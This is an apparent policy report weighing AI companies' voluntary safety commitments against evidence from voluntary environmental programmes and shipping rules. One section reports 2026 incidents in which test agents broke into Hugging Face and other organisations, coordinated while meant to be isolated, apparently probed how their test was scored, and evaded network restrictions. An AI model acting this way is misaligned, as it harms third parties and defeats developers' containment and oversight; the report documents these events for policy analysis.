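An earlier check found a similar pattern using different evidence. In 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, she found progress on red teaming, watermarks and safety research, but less evidence of progress on sharing information or rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Companies' own accounts need checking, though. Meta claimed to have kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models,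 but the researchers gave it no credit because the commitment was to share information that was not already public.

### Did specific promises do better than vague ones?

There is no clear link between how specific a commitment was and how many companies showed that they had kept it. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which is fairly specific, but at most two showed that they had an insider threat detection programme, which a company either has or lacks. Twelve earned the point for "advancing AI safety research", which could mean almost anything, but only two showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams, which is just as vague.

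The comparison also favours vague promises. When a promise set no standard, the researchers gave a point for any reasonable step, even if the company did other things that worked against it. Meta's partnerships with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

Cost and commercial benefit probably explain more of the variation. A report on a model's abilities also advertises the model, and Wang and colleagues attributed the perfect score there to market forces. Tight security around model weights costs money and slows down researchers, and customers can't see it. In the rule for when a company keeps its promise, B is high for capability reports and C is high for weight security. Specific wording does raise p by making a breach easier to recognise. When two people who have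 studied the same documents disagree about a quarter of the verdicts, a company accused of breaking its word can usually interpret the commitment in a way that clears it.

### Who delivered on the Seoul commitments?

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because each company promised a safety framework by the next summit, in France, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, gives the deadline as 10 February 2025 in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia joined the original sixteen signatories.

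Twelve of the twenty companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI published theirs in February 2025, around the deadline, though xAI's was only a draft. Nvidia seems to have been late, since an earlier version of METR's list includes the xAI draft but has Nvidia among the companies without a framework.

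| Signatories | Position | As of |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI | Framework published and since updated | June 2026 |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia | Framework published | December 2025 |
| Mistral, Zhipu (now Z.ai) | No full framework published | June 2026 |
| 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Technology Innovation Institute | No framework published | December 2025 |
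| IBM | Summary of existing AI governance only | December 2025 |
| Samsung | Framework for AI on devices only | December 2025 |

The companies that had published nothing included all three Chinese signatories, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) noted.

The companies had promised to publish a framework that contained thresholds and a commitment to stop if they could not keep risks below them. Nine days after the deadline, Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025) reported a watchdog group's finding that most of the original signatories, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had failed on at least one component.

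By December 2025, METR had found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six frameworks contained all three: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. On a strict reading, at most six of the twenty signatories had kept their commitments ten months after the deadline.

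Four of the six, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, have since weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally as a model approached a danger line, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers on evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic did so when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. The institute is not a neutral observer. It has long called for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and several of its reviewers share that concern, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Mistral told Axios that the index penalises developers who publish their model weights, because their customers decide which safety controls to build in. That may be a fair complaint about the grade, but Mistral promised a framework in 2024 regardless of its business model.

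It is hard to say whether the four companies broke the Seoul commitments by retreating, because the text lets a company's approach "evolve" as the science develops, provided it explains the change publicly. Anthropic could therefore drop a pledge to pause, give its reasons and plausibly claim to have kept the commitments. Many frameworks are also vague. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and gave them low scores. They found the wording too vague to predict what a company would do or, in some cases, to determine whether it had kept a commitment.

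### The missing model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card, a document describing a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. A Google executive told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", that the company had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. Google published a short card in mid-April. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that the model had undergone rigorous safety checks, including some by outside testers.

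Both sides had a reasonable argument. In the Seoul text, companies promise public transparency about how they assess their models, and a reader would expect that information by the time millions of people can use a model. But the text sets no deadline and doesn't define a release. If experimental releases don't count, Google published the information early, because the model became generally available only in June.

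Google published the card about two months ahead of its own schedule, most likely because of criticism in the press. The company's earlier commitments gave critics something to cite, but without the criticism Google would probably have kept to that schedule.

### The break-ins of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

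It is hard to identify a promise that OpenAI broke. The White House accord's clause against hacking came eleven weeks later. The 2023 commitments ask companies to test models for cyber capabilities, which OpenAI was doing, but don't specify how secure the tests must be. Anthropic had the same problem, disclosing on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Neither company stood to gain from these break-ins, so poor containment explains them better than a decision to cheat.

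A company has more control over when it discloses an incident. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible. Australia learned about an incident involving its Medicare portal only months later. Some delay is reasonable while a company works out what happened, but that took OpenAI about a week in the Hugging Face case. Self-interest is a more natural explanation for a delay of months, because early disclosure brings bad publicity and awkward questions from officials.

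The existing promises did little to prevent such a delay. In 2023, companies promised to "work toward" sharing information with governments. At Seoul, they promised to share sensitive details with trusted actors, including their "home governments", meaning the governments of the countries where they are headquartered. None of the twenty signatories is Australian, and neither text gives a deadline, so even a company that told its own government straight away could leave Australia waiting without clearly breaking either promise.

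### The pauses, and a model that stayed on the shelf

The case for voluntary restraint rests mostly on pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in August. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused, for two weeks, the part of its training that prepares new models for release. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

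A prior commitment may partly explain OpenAI's pause. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches "Critical" capability, and the company had said in early August that it could not rule this out for its unreleased GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's pause is harder to attribute to a commitment, because six months earlier the company had weakened its pledge to pause. The July disclosures are the obvious cause.

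OpenAI paused again in September, this time halting other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI said it did so because an agent got around network restrictions during training on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. Both accounts place an incident before the pause, but outside pressure had also been growing, with a Senate inquiry and a federal investigation already under way. The timing does not show how much each contributed. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards, which only OpenAI can judge.

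OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence of restraint. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI also promises in its framework not to deploy a model with dangerous capabilities until its safeguards are adequate.

Still, a company without any framework might have made the same decision. Few customers want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and another break-in would have been disastrous for a developer already under investigation. Self-interest, strengthened by the July incident, is probably the main explanation. The framework may also have contributed, if it was the reason OpenAI ran those tests or took their results seriously, but only people inside the company could confirm that.

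Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract by keeping one of its own rules, according to the Future of Life Institute. It refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, citing autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Immediate profit can't explain that refusal, though a wish to keep its staff might. Such a rule is also difficult to verify. According to the same account, Amodei later conceded that he didn't know how the system had been used in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, but maintained that the use hadn't crossed Anthropic's red lines because a human made the final decision.

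The US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its public release in June. Because the suspension was not voluntary, it is not evidence that AI companies have kept or broken their commitments.

### How much would have happened anyway?

It is hard to measure what a pledge added by comparing signatories with similar companies that didn't sign, because nearly every leading Western developer signed. Comparing signatories with each other doesn't isolate the pledge's effect either. In the study of the 2023 commitments, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten companies, and the first seven signatories averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for the eight that joined in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspected that the commitments were a better fit for the early signatories' existing business practices. If so,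 the higher scores reflect what those companies were already doing, not the effect of the pledge. The law firm Slaughter and May's *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* similarly noted that the companies were already red teaming before they promised to.

Among Chinese companies, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed the commitments at Seoul or later, while DeepSeek and Alibaba did not. None of the five appears to have published a framework. Five companies are too few to prove much, but signing made no apparent difference among them.

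The best evidence that the Seoul pledge had an effect is that six companies published their frameworks in roughly the same month, the month of the deadline. Some would have written one eventually, but all six are unlikely to have finished together by chance. The pledge therefore probably brought some frameworks forward and may have led to a few that would not otherwise exist. The timing is much weaker evidence about whether any company trained or released a model differently.

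Later revisions are weaker evidence, because by then the law had begun to require the same thing. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, and the European Union's code of practice asks its signatories to define measurable levels of risk. The Future of Life Institute noted that companies published fuller frameworks as these legal deadlines approached. The voluntary documents may have helped shape the laws. Several people told Transformer, for its article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, that the 2023 commitments let policymakers see prototypes of possible rules in action. That would be a further effect of the commitments, though it works by making a promise compulsory.

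Companies could document future pledges better. Wang and colleagues proposed that companies report, six months after signing, what they had done for each commitment and whether it differed from what they would have done otherwise. Anthropic already publishes a page that lists its commitments beside its actions. The six signatories of the White House accord could do the same and also list the teams, auditors and controls they already had on 28 September 2026, the day before they signed.

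## What did voluntary environmental programmes achieve without enforcement?

It is hard to tell what an AI company would have done without its pledges. Polluters are easier to study, because many US factories have had to report their toxic releases since 1987 to a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory. Economists have used it to compare companies that joined voluntary programmes with companies that didn't. In Europe, official tests of new cars allow a similar check on a promise by car makers. Many of these programmes reached their targets or came close, but most careful estimates of the difference they made are small, and some are zero.

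### The 33/50 programme

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began inviting companies to cut their releases of seventeen toxic chemicals, including benzene, mercury and lead. Maxwell and colleagues linked the decline in these chemicals to membership of conservation groups. The programme was called 33/50 because the EPA aimed to cut total national releases by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995, compared with 1988.

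The numerical targets applied only to the country as a whole. A participating company could choose its own goal and timetable, or make a general commitment with no number. It faced no penalty for missing its goal or dropping out. Innes and Sam (2008) quote the agency's assurance that taking part was "enforcement neutral", meaning that companies that joined would get no relief from normal inspections and those that declined would get no extra scrutiny. Participants received technical information, a certificate and a mention in the agency's reports.

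The programme appeared to be very successful. EPA (1999) reported that releases halved from 1,496 million pounds in 1988 to 748 million in 1994, meeting the final target a year early. By 1995 they were down 55%. Nearly 1,300 companies had joined, only 13% of those eligible, but they accounted for more than 60% of the 1988 releases. Their releases fell by 64% between 1988 and 1995, compared with 40% for companies that did not join. The agency could measure the pledges of 779 companies against the 1988 figures, and 593 of those companies met or exceeded their pledges.

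But the 1988 baseline gave the programme credit for cuts that companies made before it existed. The agency sent the first invitations in March 1991. Releases had already fallen by 15% by the end of 1990, and by the end of 1991 they had fallen by 32%, within a percentage point of the first target. The companies with measurable pledges promised to cut 370 million pounds, but they had already cut 164 million pounds of that, or 44%, before the agency invited anyone. A company that had just finished a clean-up therefore had an incentive to join, because it could receive a certificate for work it had already done.

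Some of the later cuts were also due to binding rules. Two of the seventeen chemicals damage the ozone layer, and the United States banned their production from 1996 under an international treaty, the Montreal Protocol. Those two account for about 180 million pounds of the 824-million-pound fall in releases between 1988 and 1995. Releases of the other fifteen also fell by half, so the ban doesn't explain the whole decline.

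*Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases* (Bi and Khanna, 2008) gives two more reasons for doubt about what the programme achieved. Congress had classed the programme's chemicals as hazardous air pollutants in 1990, so companies could expect strict technology standards for them whether they joined or not. A company could also reduce its reported releases by recycling more waste instead of producing less, because the programme's totals left out waste sent for recycling.

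In 1994, while the 33/50 programme was still running, Congress's auditor, the GAO, concluded in *Toxic Substances* that not all of the reductions could be credited to the programme. The GAO also found it difficult to tell whether the reductions recorded in the national database were real and permanent.

A simple way to allow for earlier trends is to compare how fast each group was cutting before and during the programme. The yearly rates in this table are calculated from EPA's totals.

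| Companies | Fall per year, 1988–1990 (before) | Fall per year, 1990–1995 (during) | Total fall, 1988–1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made a measurable pledge and met it | 11.7% | 19.1% | 73% |
| Made a measurable pledge and missed it | 7.7% | 0.2% rise | 14% |
| All participants | 10.8% | 14.6% | 64% |
| Non-participants | 3.6% | 8.5% | 40% |

Before the programme began, participants were already cutting about three times as fast as non-participants. Both groups then sped up, non-participants by slightly more (4.9 percentage points a year, against 3.8 for participants), so this comparison shows no effect from joining.

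The comparison is crude, though. Two years is a short time to judge a trend, and the programme may have influenced companies that never joined. The agency invited about 7,500 companies and gave them all access to its advice on preventing pollution. If non-participants used that advice, comparing them with participants understates what the programme achieved.

The 186 companies that missed their pledges had promised to cut their releases by 54 million pounds. They cut 14 million, all of it before the programme started. Between 1990 and 1995 their releases rose slightly, while those of companies that had promised nothing fell by 36%. Some of the 186 may have grown faster than they expected. Whatever the reason, they faced no penalty for missing their pledges, and they had benefited from the publicity of joining.

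### Why economists still disagree about 33/50

More careful studies try to separate the effect of joining from the differences between companies that joined and companies that didn't. Khanna and Damon's *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (1999) found that public recognition and the hope of avoiding future liabilities and compliance costs were strong reasons for chemical companies to join. According to Bi and Khanna's review of the research, the study also found that participation significantly reduced releases between 1989 and 1993.

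Later researchers reached different conclusions. Vidovic and Neha Khanna (not Madhu Khanna, who co-wrote the other two papers) argued in 2007 that the effect disappears after accounting for cuts made before the programme and changes that affected all companies in a given year. Gamper-Rabindran (2006) left out the two ozone-depleting chemicals and found reductions in some industries but not in others. Innes and Sam found significant reductions during the programme and in the three years after it ended.

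The EPA counted a whole company as a participant in its 33/50 program even if only one of its factories took part, which is part of the reason the program's effect is hard to measure. Bi and Khanna found that only 1,033 of the 5,832 factories owned by participating companies in their data had made a commitment themselves. In the published version of their work, *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (2012), they concluded that participating factories cut their releases significantly faster than the rest. The effect looked weaker in company-level data, as one would expect if most of the factories counted as participants weren't taking part.

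Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, also used factory-level data but found no effect. Their main sample had 2,034 factories, all owned by listed companies that had joined the programme, but only 126 of the factories had made their own commitment. Releases fell by 46.3% at those factories and by 42.8% at the others. After allowing for each factory's size, past emissions, and regulatory and local pressure, Vidovic and Khanna could not distinguish the effect of a factory's commitment from zero.

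The two papers answer slightly different questions. Vidovic and Khanna compared factories whose owners had all joined, so their method would miss any cuts in releases that head office ordered at every factory. With only 126 committed factories, they could also have missed a moderate effect. Bi and Khanna compared committed factories with all the other eligible ones. This comparison captures the influence of head office but makes it harder to rule out other differences between companies.

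By a rough calculation, the country would have released about 140 million pounds more in 1995 if participants' releases had fallen after 1990 only as fast as everyone else's. That is 17% of the total fall since 1988. This estimate is generous in attributing the whole gap between the two groups to the programme, since participants were already well ahead, but it leaves out any influence on companies that didn't join. 33/50 probably sped up clean-ups at some factories, but most of the 55% fall would very likely have happened without it.

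### Responsible Care

Responsible Care, the chemical industry's own programme, had no numerical target. Its pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could therefore comply by using less paper in its offices. Each member's chief executive had to sign the company's annual self-assessment, but no outsider had to check it.

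King and Lenox tested the programme using data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted emissions by toxicity and counted a factory as dirty if it emitted more than expected for its size and line of business. Companies with dirtier factories were more likely to be members, which fits the argument that weak performers have the most to gain from joining. King and Lenox found no evidence that members improved faster than other companies.

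In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger call that study hard to interpret. In one of the study's models, members cut pollution more slowly than non-members, and in the other, the difference was not statistically significant. Few factories had joined or left during the period, so there was little to compare. The data on changes in output were also poor. A factory whose output fell by a fifth was supposed to report a ratio of 0.8, but might report 8 or 80.

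Their own 2013 study covers 2,735 plants and 1,523 companies between 1988 and 2001. It measures toxic air pollution per employee because output figures for each plant were not available. The main problem was again that members differed from non-members to begin with. To deal with this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used information about a company's other plants. Suppose local pressure in New Jersey leads Dow Chemical to join Responsible Care. Its Louisiana plant then becomes a member's plant too, for reasons unrelated to conditions in Louisiana. If the programme works, pollution at that plant should fall compared with similar plants whose owners didn't join.

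The estimated effect of membership of the programme was a small increase in pollution that could easily be due to chance, with a 95% confidence interval from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. In several versions of the analysis, members' plants did 7–9% worse than comparable plants. Pollution per employee was falling by about 6% a year across the sample, so an effect of that size would have cancelled more than a year of progress. Only about 1% of members' plants had a significant reduction that could be attributed to the programme.

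This result calls for caution. The unadjusted figures point the other way, with members' average pollution per employee falling by 11.8% a year in the 1990s and other companies' by only 2.6%. The conclusion therefore depends on how well the researchers adjusted for members' larger plants and dirtier lines of business. Their method also assumes that a cleaner process found at one plant doesn't become much cheaper for its sister plants to adopt. That seems doubtful within a single company, although the data passed the standard statistical checks.

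A defender of the programme could also object that these studies measure the wrong thing, because several of Responsible Care's codes deal with accidents and emergencies rather than routine emissions. King and Lenox left accidents out of their study because accidents are too rare to reveal much about a company's performance. Responsible Care might therefore have made another Bhopal less likely, but the pollution studies can't show whether it did.

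Gamper-Rabindran and Finger concluded that it would be premature to rely on similar programmes that have neither outside certification nor penalties. Responsible Care did not require certification before 2002. Its six codes still closely resemble the White House accord's four layers, because both mainly prescribe procedures rather than results. The industries are also in similar situations. According to Jennifer Nash, trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and government distrust or consider inherently unsafe.

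### ISO 14001

The accord also requires an external auditor, which brings it closer to ISO 14001, an environmental management standard that the International Organization for Standardization published in 1996. A certified site must have an environmental policy, set its own objectives, train its staff, appoint someone to run the system, and review its performance. An outside auditor checks that the system exists and works. The standard sets no emission limits, so a heavily polluting factory can be certified if it manages its pollution systematically.

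*Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) examined more than 3,000 US facilities that the Clean Air Act treats as major sources of pollution. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. The difference remained after adjusting for each facility's earlier emissions and compliance record, and for the possibility that cleaner facilities were more likely to seek certification.

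Other studies are less encouraging. Barla (2007) followed 37 pulp and paper mills in Quebec and found that certification did not reduce their discharges of suspended solids or waste water. The evidence was mixed for a third measure, the discharge of waste that uses up oxygen in rivers. Blackman (2012) studied Mexican plants and found that a recent fine made a plant more likely to seek certification, but certified plants were then fined about as often as similar uncertified plants.

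These results don't necessarily conflict. The facilities in Potoski and Prakash's study were already under one of the strictest air pollution laws in the world, with inspectors who could fine them. A management system helps a company that has a reason to cut its emissions, but a company that mainly wants to repair its reputation after a fine may need only the certificate.

### The European car makers' agreement

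In July 1998 the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association made a much more definite promise. By 2008, the new cars its members sold in the European Union would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre, 25% less than in 1995. Japanese and Korean makers promised the same for 2009. An official test would measure emissions, and the European Commission made clear that it would consider legislation if the industry missed the target.

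The industry missed its target, though not by a wide margin. Average emissions of new cars fell from about 186 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre in 1995 to about 154 grams in 2008, roughly 70% of the promised reduction. That figure overstates the agreement's effect, because many buyers were switching to diesel cars, which emit less carbon dioxide per kilometre and which several governments taxed more lightly.

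One weakness was that the target applied to the industry's average and no single manufacturer had a quota. A maker of heavy luxury cars could therefore leave the reductions to makers of small ones, which is the free riding that Dawson and Segerson describe. The threatened legislation was also slow to arrive. The Commission concluded only in 2007 that the voluntary approach would not reach the target, and the European Union adopted a binding rule in 2009. A manufacturer for which the rule would have been expensive benefited considerably from eleven years without it, even if it had always expected the rule to come.

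The rule set a looser average of 130 grams, but it gave each manufacturer its own target, phased in between 2012 and 2015. A manufacturer that missed its target had to pay up to €95 per excess gram for every car it sold. The average for new cars fell below 130 grams in 2013, two years before the final deadline.

The fine succeeded to some extent where the promise had failed, but the official figures came from laboratory tests, and manufacturers became better at doing well in them. In the early 2000s, cars emitted roughly 10% more on the road than in the laboratory. By the mid-2010s, the gap had grown to about 40%, so much of the apparent reduction in emissions did not happen on the road. A developer that faced a large fine whenever its model failed a particular safety test would have a similar reason to train models to pass that test.

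### When do companies follow through?

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) tested when a promise to self-regulate leads to better compliance with the law. They studied US industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, including some that had committed to police their own compliance.

Facilities were more likely to keep the commitment when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions, perhaps because signing was enough to placate the regulator. Facilities with poor compliance records were also less likely to keep it. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can make use of a company's willingness to behave well but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

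This complicates the argument that a background threat makes voluntary agreements work. A threat may get companies to sign, but someone still has to monitor what they do afterwards. The six companies signed the White House accord without any publicly known, explicit threat of sanctions, which is a mildly good sign on Short and Toffel's evidence. But no federal inspector visits AI developers the way Clean Air Act inspectors visit factories.

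Two broader reviews suggest that the cases here are fairly typical. In *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy* (2003), the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, concluded that most programmes seemed to have met their targets. But it found only a few cases in which the environment had improved significantly more than it would have without the programme. Negotiators had often chosen targets that companies were going to reach anyway. *Reality Check* (Morgenstern and Pizer, 2007) collected studies of seven programmes in the United States, Europe and Japan, including 33/50. The programmes generally had a modest effect, and none of the studies found convincing evidence of a dramatic improvement.

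### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

The table compares the two programmes that had numerical targets with the White House accord, which has none.

| | 33/50 | European car makers | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable harm | Pounds of each chemical released | Grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre | No agreed unit, though known break-ins can be counted |
| Baseline data | Compulsory yearly reports from 1987 | Official test results from 1995 | None |
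| Number of firms | 1,294 of about 10,000 eligible | About a dozen European makers, plus Japanese and Korean ones | Six |
| Speed of change | Seven years from baseline to final target | Ten years from promise to target | Several new models a year |
| Existing law behind the programme | Clean Air Act, compulsory disclosure, Montreal Protocol | Compulsory testing of new cars, credible threat of a binding limit | Some state laws on AI, general laws against hacking |

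Journalists and officials can follow six AI companies individually, which nobody could do with 1,294, and each company knows that an accident would probably be traced to it. But six companies are far too few for the statistical methods that economists used to study polluters. Even with more than 1,500 companies, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger could not measure the effect of Responsible Care precisely.

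The speed of AI development makes the accord harder still to evaluate. The 33/50 programme ended in 1995, and economists were still disputing its effect in 2012. A study of the accord published after a similar delay would describe models that nobody had used for years. To judge whether the accord is working, officials will have to rely on quicker and rougher evidence, such as the number of times the companies' agents enter systems without permission.

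The type of harm matters most. Routine pollution happens every day, so a company can measure it and reduce it a little each year. With the worst AI risks, as with Bhopal, a company with poor controls may go years without a disaster and then cause a very large one. A good record over two or three years would show little about the risk of catastrophe, for the same reason that King and Lenox could not use accidents to judge chemical companies.

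These environmental programmes also tested voluntary promises under favourable conditions, because all of them operated alongside binding law. American factories had to obey the Clean Air Act whether or not they joined a voluntary programme, and European car makers had to put every new model through an official test. Even with that support, most of the measured effects were small. The accord has much less law behind it, so there is little reason to expect a larger effect from its procedures alone.

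Supporters of the accord could reply that AI developers have stronger reasons to be careful than chemical companies had. An agent that breaks into another company's servers embarrasses its developer at once, whereas the victims of air pollution often can't tell which factory harmed them. This is a fair point about break-ins that the victim notices, but it is weaker when only the developer knows about an intrusion, or when the developer finds a dangerous ability in testing and doesn't disclose it.

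Compulsory reporting made the greatest difference to the pollution programmes by letting outsiders check their results. Joining 33/50 was voluntary, but companies had to report their releases whether or not they joined. Vidovic and Khanna relied on those reports because other researchers had found that companies disclosed their greenhouse gas cuts selectively when disclosure was voluntary. Without the reports, the EPA could still have announced that 33/50 had met its targets, but economists could not have found out how much of the fall in releases came before the EPA sent its first invitations.

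## Can a standard be designed so that compliance needs little enforcement?

Outsiders could check the results of 33/50 only after factories had released their chemicals. Rules that make a breach visible before it does any harm may need little punishment to back them up. The best-studied example comes from shipping, where two sets of rules covered the same pollution from the same ships but had very different results. The governments and the period were also the same, and only the design of the rules differed. Both sets were binding international law, however, so the case is weak evidence of whether companies keep voluntary promises.

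### Two ways to keep oil out of the sea

After a tanker delivers crude oil, some of it sticks to the tank walls. Crews used to fill some empty tanks with seawater to steady the ship, wash out the others, and pump the oily water overboard on the way to the next port. Mitchell (1994), in *Regime design matters*, puts the oil left behind at about 300 tons a voyage. By the 1970s, tankers were discharging an estimated million tons of oil a year.

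Governments first tried to limit the discharges. Under a 1954 treaty, water that a ship pumped out within fifty miles of a coast could contain at most 100 parts of oil per million. In 1969 governments agreed on stricter limits, which took effect in 1978. Near the coast, ships were not allowed to leave a visible trace of oil. Farther out, a ship could release at most 60 litres of oil per mile and one fifteen-thousandth of its capacity over the whole voyage, which is ten tons for a ship that carries 150,000 tons.

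Crews could meet these limits without new equipment. They collected the oily water in one tank, waited for the oil to float, drained the water from below it and loaded the next cargo on top of what remained.

In 1973 and 1978, governments added equipment rules in a new treaty, MARPOL. The rules covered segregated ballast tanks, which hold only seawater and have their own pipes, so the water never touches oil. They also covered crude oil washing, in which the crew sprays the cargo tanks with oil from the cargo instead of seawater, so that much of the residue is delivered with the cargo.

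Most signs suggested that tankers would comply better with the discharge limits than with the requirement for segregated tanks. Governments had adopted the limits unanimously, and oil companies had promoted them. The tank requirement passed in 1973 by thirty votes to seven, over the opposition of France, Japan, Norway and other countries with large shipbuilding or tanker industries. *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (Mitchell, 1995), a teaching case in which students predict which rules tankers obeyed, puts the cost of segregated tanks at $5 million per ship and $1,500 per voyage, with no economic return. One analyst predicted in 1978 that compliance would be "negligible".

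### What the tankers did

Nearly all large tankers had the required equipment by the end of 1991, according to the abridged version of Mitchell's article reprinted in Simmons and Steinberg's *International Law and International Relations* (2006).

| Year the tanker was built | Required equipment | Share that had it |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 or earlier | Segregated tanks or crude oil washing | 94% |
| 1980–1982 | Segregated tanks | 98% |
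| After 1982 | Both | 98% |

The record on discharges was much worse. In surveys from 1972 to 1977, oil companies' tankers still released about three times as much as the 1969 agreement would allow. Independent tankers, about two-thirds of the fleet, released roughly thirty times the limit. The limit became law only in 1978, so these ships were not yet violating it, but few could have met it without suddenly changing their habits. Later evidence suggests that many did not change. In its studies, the US National Academy of Sciences assumed that half the fleet was exceeding the limit on total discharges in 1981 and 15–20% in 1989, and independent owners' representatives admitted that violations were common.

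The evidence on discharges is weaker than the evidence on equipment because nobody could count discharges in the middle of an ocean, which also made the limits hard to enforce. A researcher can look up a ship's tanks in a register, but the equipment figures show what owners installed, not whether crews used it. Crews can leave a washing machine idle, though segregated tanks are harder to misuse. Most experts agreed that deliberate discharges had fallen since MARPOL took effect.

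Some of this compliance would have happened without the treaty. Crude oil washing saved a tanker operator about $9,000 a voyage, and owners put it on 95% of large tankers built between 1980 and 1982, when the rules required only segregated tanks. Segregated tanks are a better test of the treaty's effect because they cost owners money and saved them none. Owners of older ships could choose between the two, and they fitted washing equipment to 89% of those ships and segregated tanks to 36% (some ships had both). On new ships, where segregated tanks were required, 98% had them, so the rule had a large effect beyond what owners would have done anyway.

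American pressure can't explain the difference by itself. The United States helped get the rule adopted by threatening to require segregated tanks unilaterally. But it received less than 20% of the world's oil imports, so owners could have equipped enough ships to serve American ports and left the rest unchanged.

### Why precise limits failed

The discharge limits were clear and numerical, but a government had to complete several steps to punish a breach, and most cases failed at one of them.

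1. Someone had to find the oil. Captains had to record their discharges, but few would incriminate themselves, so governments relied on ships and aircraft to search for slicks.
2. Someone had to connect the slick to a ship, which had often gone by then, and show that it had released more than the limit.
3. A government with authority over the ship had to prosecute. For discharges on the high seas, that was the country where the owner had registered it. Such countries earned fees from registrations and risked losing them if they were strict.
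4. The fine had to hurt. Between 1983 and 1990, coastal and port states convicted and fined fewer than a third of the violators they detected in their own waters. The average fine since 1975 had never exceeded $7,000.

Even a captain who was certain to be spotted faced an expected fine of less than $2,400, by a rough calculation from those two figures. In terms of the rule for when a company keeps a promise, both p (the chance that outsiders recognise a breach) and S (the sanction) were low.

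The limit on a ship's total discharge was supposed to make violations easier to prove. A tanker that arrived to load oil with clean tanks must have dumped its residue at sea, so an inspector in port could identify a violator without aerial surveillance. But the inspectors who could do this worked in oil-exporting countries, which cared little about marine pollution and feared that strict checks would send tankers to a neighbour's port. An industry official told Mitchell that there was no record of any prosecution under this rule.

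### Why the equipment rules worked

A captain can secretly dump oil at night, but an owner who wants a tanker without segregated tanks needs three other parties to cooperate. A shipyard has to build it, a classification society (a private body that inspects ships against construction standards) has to certify it, and an insurer, which relies on the society's inspection to set its price, has to cover it. All three would know about the breach before the ship carried any oil, and any of them could stop it by refusing. An official at Shell explained that tankers "cannot get insurance without certification, and can't get certification without compliance".

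Classification societies had reason to refuse certificates to illegal ships whether or not they cared about pollution. Certifying one would damage a society's reputation and cause trouble with insurers, and its inspectors were already working through a long checklist, so a few more items added little work. Governments also saved effort by checking for pollution compliance during broader inspections. Fourteen European states agreed in 1982 to inspect a quarter of the ships entering their ports each year for breaches of maritime treaties. Several had opposed segregated tanks, but all of them included the pollution certificate in their checks.

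Inspectors also had far less to watch under the equipment rule. Mitchell calculated that a tanker making ten trips a year for thirty years could break the discharge limit 300 times but the equipment rule only once. An owner who paid for segregated tanks could see that competitors had paid too, whereas a captain who kept to the discharge limit had good reason to think that rivals were saving money by ignoring it.

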